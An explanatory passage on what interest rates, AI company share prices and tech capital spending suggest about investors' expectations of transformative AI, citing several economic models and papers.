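### Other reasons for low yields

Investors may be wrong, or may not have thought much about AI. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. If markets are making that mistake, investors who recognize it could make a large profit. If the thirty-year real rate rose from 3 to 6 percent, a bond with a single payment in thirty years would lose 58 percent of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. But the bet pays off early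 only if other investors change their minds, and extra money is worth less to people who expect to be rich soon anyway.

Yields could also stay low if the gains from AI went to only a few people. The formula uses the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year but they expected only 1 percent for themselves, the rate would be 2 percent. The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models with opposite results. According to the financial news company Blockworks, rates rise sharply in one because people rush to invest, and fall in the other because they rush to save.

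The economist Scott Sumner wrote in response to Halperin's interview that models with falling interest rates make implausible assumptions about income. These models also need a reason for bond buyers to accept 3 percent if machines earned far more. The buyers would have to be unable to buy a share in the machines, or unwilling to take the risk.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". The kind of growth matters because new products can keep extra money valuable. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them, even if they expected to be much richer. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise in this case, or if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's.

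### What AI share prices can show

The share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret than interest rates as a guide to what investors expect from AI. Faster growth can raise a company's future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value them. Suppose η is 2 and a company's payouts to shareholders grow as fast as the economy. With growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent and the share is worth 33 times its yearly payout. With growth of 10 percent, the rate is 21 percent and the share is worth 9 times its payout. If η is below 1, faster growth makes the share more valuable instead.

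Chow and colleagues give further reasons for caution about share prices. Extinction would make all shares worthless, a government might take over a company that developed very powerful AI, and the most successful company might not be listed on a stock exchange. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement around AI releases in either the S&P 500 index of large American companies or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia.

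High share prices suggest that investors expect AI companies to make large profits, but those profits could come at the expense of other companies and workers. If AI companies' profits rose from 1 to 5 percent of GDP over ten years, their shares could become several times as valuable while the economy kept growing at 2 percent a year.

Investment plans are a more direct sign of what the companies expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and should spend about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Windfall Trust's summary of the paper, *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, AI would add about 5 percent to GDP by 2030 even in a scenario without an extreme boom. That is well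 above Acemoglu's estimate but far from explosive growth. The companies may also be wrong about their prospects.

Investors might also buy AI shares as insurance, so a high price could reflect fear of AI as well as hope. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) describes a singularity in which total consumption rises by 50 percent but the typical investor's share of it halves, leaving this investor 25 percent poorer. AI companies' dividends rise just when the investor most needs the money. In the model, a 1 percent yearly chance of such an event makes AI shares about twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends.

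AI agents wrote everything in the paper except the preface and most of one appendix, and Chen acknowledges that one of its propositions is wrong as written. The valuation result does not depend on that proposition, but the size of the result should get little weight because, with no risk of a singularity, the same assumptions imply a safe real interest rate of nearly 13 percent, more than four times the actual one.

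The same fear would also make investors want safe bonds. On Chen's assumptions, a 1 percent yearly chance of the singularity lowers the safe interest rate by more than two percentage points. Low yields are therefore much better evidence against a boom that investors expect to share in than against one they expect will make them poorer.
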